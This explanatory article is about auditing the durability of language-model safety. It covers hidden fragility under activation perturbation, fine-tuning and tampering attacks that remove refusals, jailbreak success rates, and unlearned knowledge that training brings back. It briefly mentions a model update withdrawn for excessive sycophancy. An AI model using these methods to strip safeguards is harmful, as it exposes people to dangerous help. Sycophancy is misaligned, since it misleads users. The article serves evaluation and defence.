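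Suppose two models refuse a request about explosives, and in both the logit of "cannot" is 5 higher than the logit of "Sure". An observer can't tell them apart, even with access to output probabilities. An auditor then makes an equally small internal change to each model. The lead of "cannot" falls to 4 in the first model, which still refuses, and to −3 in the second, which starts to comply. The initial measurement was accurate for both models, but it didn't show how easily an internal change could remove the lead.

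A refusal can also mislead if the model has recognised the test, but the two models above would differ even if neither had recognised it. Further training and unusual prompts change a model's internal state, so an auditor has good reason to care about this difference.

### Altered models that passed the usual tests

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) showed that two models can refuse harmful requests similarly even though one is fragile inside. They did this by deliberately altering copies of three small open-weight models. They call the difference between what the usual tests certify and what a perturbation reveals the "audit gap".

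Without any perturbation, the altered versions looked at least as safe as the originals on 60 direct harmful requests, and they answered harmless questions about as often. The researchers also trained a probe on each original's activations to separate refusals from harmful answers. The probe scored the original and altered versions almost identically, so an auditor who only read activations would have missed the problem too.

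The match was less convincing for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals. The altered Llama model complied with 5 of 15 and the original with none. That difference could be chance with so few prompts, and for Gemma it went slightly the other way. But a larger set of jailbreaks might have distinguished the altered Llama from the original without any internal access.

The perturbations separated the versions clearly. In each cell below, the first figure is for the original and the second for the altered version.

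| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, no perturbation | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Harmful answers, small targeted change | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Harmful answers, random change of the same size | 1% / 0% | 5% / 1% | 12% / 7% |
| Steps of harmful training to reach 80% harmful answers | 10 / 5 | 17 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

The random changes had little effect, so disturbance alone doesn't explain why the altered models failed. The researchers also copied activations from the altered models into the originals, which made the originals give harmful answers to between 17% and 55% of requests. When they copied in the originals' own activations instead, the figure was at most 13%.

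In the training test, Jiang and colleagues checked the models every five steps, so they could not record a result below 5. The training examples came from the same source as some of the data used to make the altered versions, which may have given those versions a head start. With harmful examples from an unrelated source, the altered Gemma needed about 13 steps, compared with 20 for the original. The altered Llama and Qwen still needed only 5, compared with about 12 and 18 for their originals.

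The Qwen column shows why a perturbation test needs a reference. The original Qwen gave harmful answers to 48% of requests under the targeted change, nearly as many as the altered Gemma at 54%. An auditor who saw either figure alone couldn't tell whether anything unusual had happened to the model. They would also need results from the same model before the intervention, or at least from a similar one, and from the random control.

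Jiang and colleagues also audited five released models with 7 to 9 billion weights, four of them safety-trained and one with its safety training removed. None of the four showed a gap close to that in the altered models. Qwen2.5-7B gave 16 harmful answers to 60 requests when pushed in a targeted direction and 8 when pushed in a random one. This is probably a real but modest weakness, although the comparison used only one random direction. A Llama model whose developers had hardened its internal state gave no harmful answers in any test.

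The researchers call their result an existence proof that a model can pass the usual tests and still be fragile. They don't claim that ordinary training produces such models or that prompts alone could exploit the weakness, so it would be wrong to treat every model that passes behavioural tests as suspect. But an auditor who has white-box access should also perturb the model at a few middle layers, with random controls, and measure how quickly harmful training changes its behaviour.

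### Powers that ordinary users lack

A developer might object that nobody using a chatbot through a website can edit its activations or retrain it. If a safeguard fails only when someone does either, it arguably hasn't failed in any way that matters to customers.

The objection doesn't work for models with downloadable weights. Anyone can modify the weights, and most people don't have to, because others share modified versions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

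Some hosted services also let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model is now very old, but hosted fine-tuning is still common.

The objection is strongest for a hosted service that doesn't offer fine-tuning. The case for perturbing such a model is that it helps predict attacks nobody has thought of yet. An auditor can't try every prompt, so the worst answer they find may not be the worst one possible. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) borrows the engineering principle that a building must withstand several times its normal load.

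Researchers compared fine-tuning attacks with prompt attacks on 65 versions of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, each trained to forget biology knowledge that people could misuse. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a prompt attack it had kept secret from the other researchers, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. If a little fine-tuning doesn't bring the knowledge back, an undiscovered prompt probably won't either.

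This evidence is narrower than one might expect from 65 versions, because all of them came from one model and 64 were snapshots from eight training methods. The test can also greatly overstate the risk from attackers who can only send prompts. One method lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, while the best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66%.

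For a hosted service, passing a perturbation test is reassuring, and failing one is a reason to test the model more thoroughly with prompts. Jiang and colleagues ran such prompt tests on one pair of models, using an automated search for jailbreaks. The search succeeded on 13 of 25 requests to the altered Llama and 4 of 25 to the original, so in this case the model that was fragile under internal perturbation was also easier to jailbreak with prompts.

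### What travels with the weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run them without a run-time concept filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes safeguards outside the model as trivial to disable once the weights are public. An auditor doesn't need a perturbation test to measure this risk, because an attacker starts with the rate of harmful answers the model gives with the filter off. For Steerling-8B's base model, that rate would be the 80% Guide Labs measured without concept control. With concept control, it measured 29%.

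Fine-tuning is the more useful of the two for downloadable models because it changes the weights that people download, but more training can undo it. An auditor should also test whether suppression that a developer has written permanently into the weights survives more training.

Tampering can undo most safety training fairly easily. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1. Every model, including five that researchers had specially protected, scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the scores too, so a customer could weaken a safeguard without meaning to.

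Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. Without that limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the test from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may agree to help with a weapon, but its answers are unlikely to be useful. Defences need the same check. A defence called TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but before any attack the protected model scored only about 18% on the ability test, compared with 45% for the unprotected one.

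A removable filter is much less of a concern in a hosted service, because users can't reach the code. The developer can also correct mistakes. Casper and colleagues give the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because the model had become excessively sycophantic. OpenAI couldn't have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because it can't reliably stop people using copies they already have.

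The pressure on a hosted service comes mainly from prompts, so the auditor should spend most of the time testing prompts. If customers can fine-tune the model, the auditor should also fine-tune it through the same service and then repeat the tests of effect, since further training can weaken either kind of intervention.

### Whether removed knowledge comes back

Some developers claim that their model no longer contains dangerous knowledge, usually because of "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove it. Actual removal would be a much stronger safeguard for downloadable weights, since users couldn't extract the knowledge from the model.

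Retraining can test whether unlearning removed facts from a model, but a model retrained on those same facts may just learn them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining models on some of the unlearned facts and asking about others, which nobody could have guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on those other facts, so a model that had answered 80% of the questions correctly before unlearning would have returned to about 70%. The knowledge must still have been in the weights, and unlearning had mainly made it harder to reach.

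Later work found similar results. Che and colleagues needed at most 16 training steps and 128 examples to reverse each unlearning method that left the model useful. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that forgotten information can return after training on harmless sentences with the same form as the forgotten ones but about other people or things. An auditor should therefore include some training on harmless text in the test.

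The choice of facts also affects how hard removal is. Researchers often teach a model invented facts and then try to remove them. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that, in models that handle both text and images, these planted facts disappear much faster than knowledge from the original training. A developer who demonstrates removal on planted facts has therefore tested the easier case.

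Keeping the knowledge out from the start seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on such texts. A method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text failed much sooner, even when the new training text came from Wikipedia. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

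*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) casts doubt on part of that result. The same model can have different sets of weights that produce identical outputs but respond differently to training. When the researchers rewrote the filtered model's weights in this way, it learned the attack examples almost as well as the unfiltered one. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made it slower to learn than the filtered model. The training runs lasted fewer than 300 steps, so they don't establish what happens over thousands. Still, the results show that an auditor can't infer durability from the absence of the information, and that a retraining test on a single version of the weights may overstate the model's resistance to retraining.

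*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further than filtering by actively suppressing a topic during pretraining, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model with about 1 billion parameters needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after unlearning. The roughly 20-fold increase over filtering is impressive, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the original training text. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

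A developer who claims that a safeguard persists has to state how much pressure it withstood. The number of training steps isn't enough, because a step can cover a handful of examples or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A developer could claim, for example, that after training on 10 million tokens of a specified kind of text, the model still scored below 30% on unseen questions where guessing gives 25%, and that its general ability hadn't dropped. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that developers state the estimated effort needed to bypass their safeguards, but few developers publish any such test. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running harmful fine-tuning tests before release.

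It also matters who applied the pressure. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other teams attacked such defences, even the best survived only several hundred steps of training.
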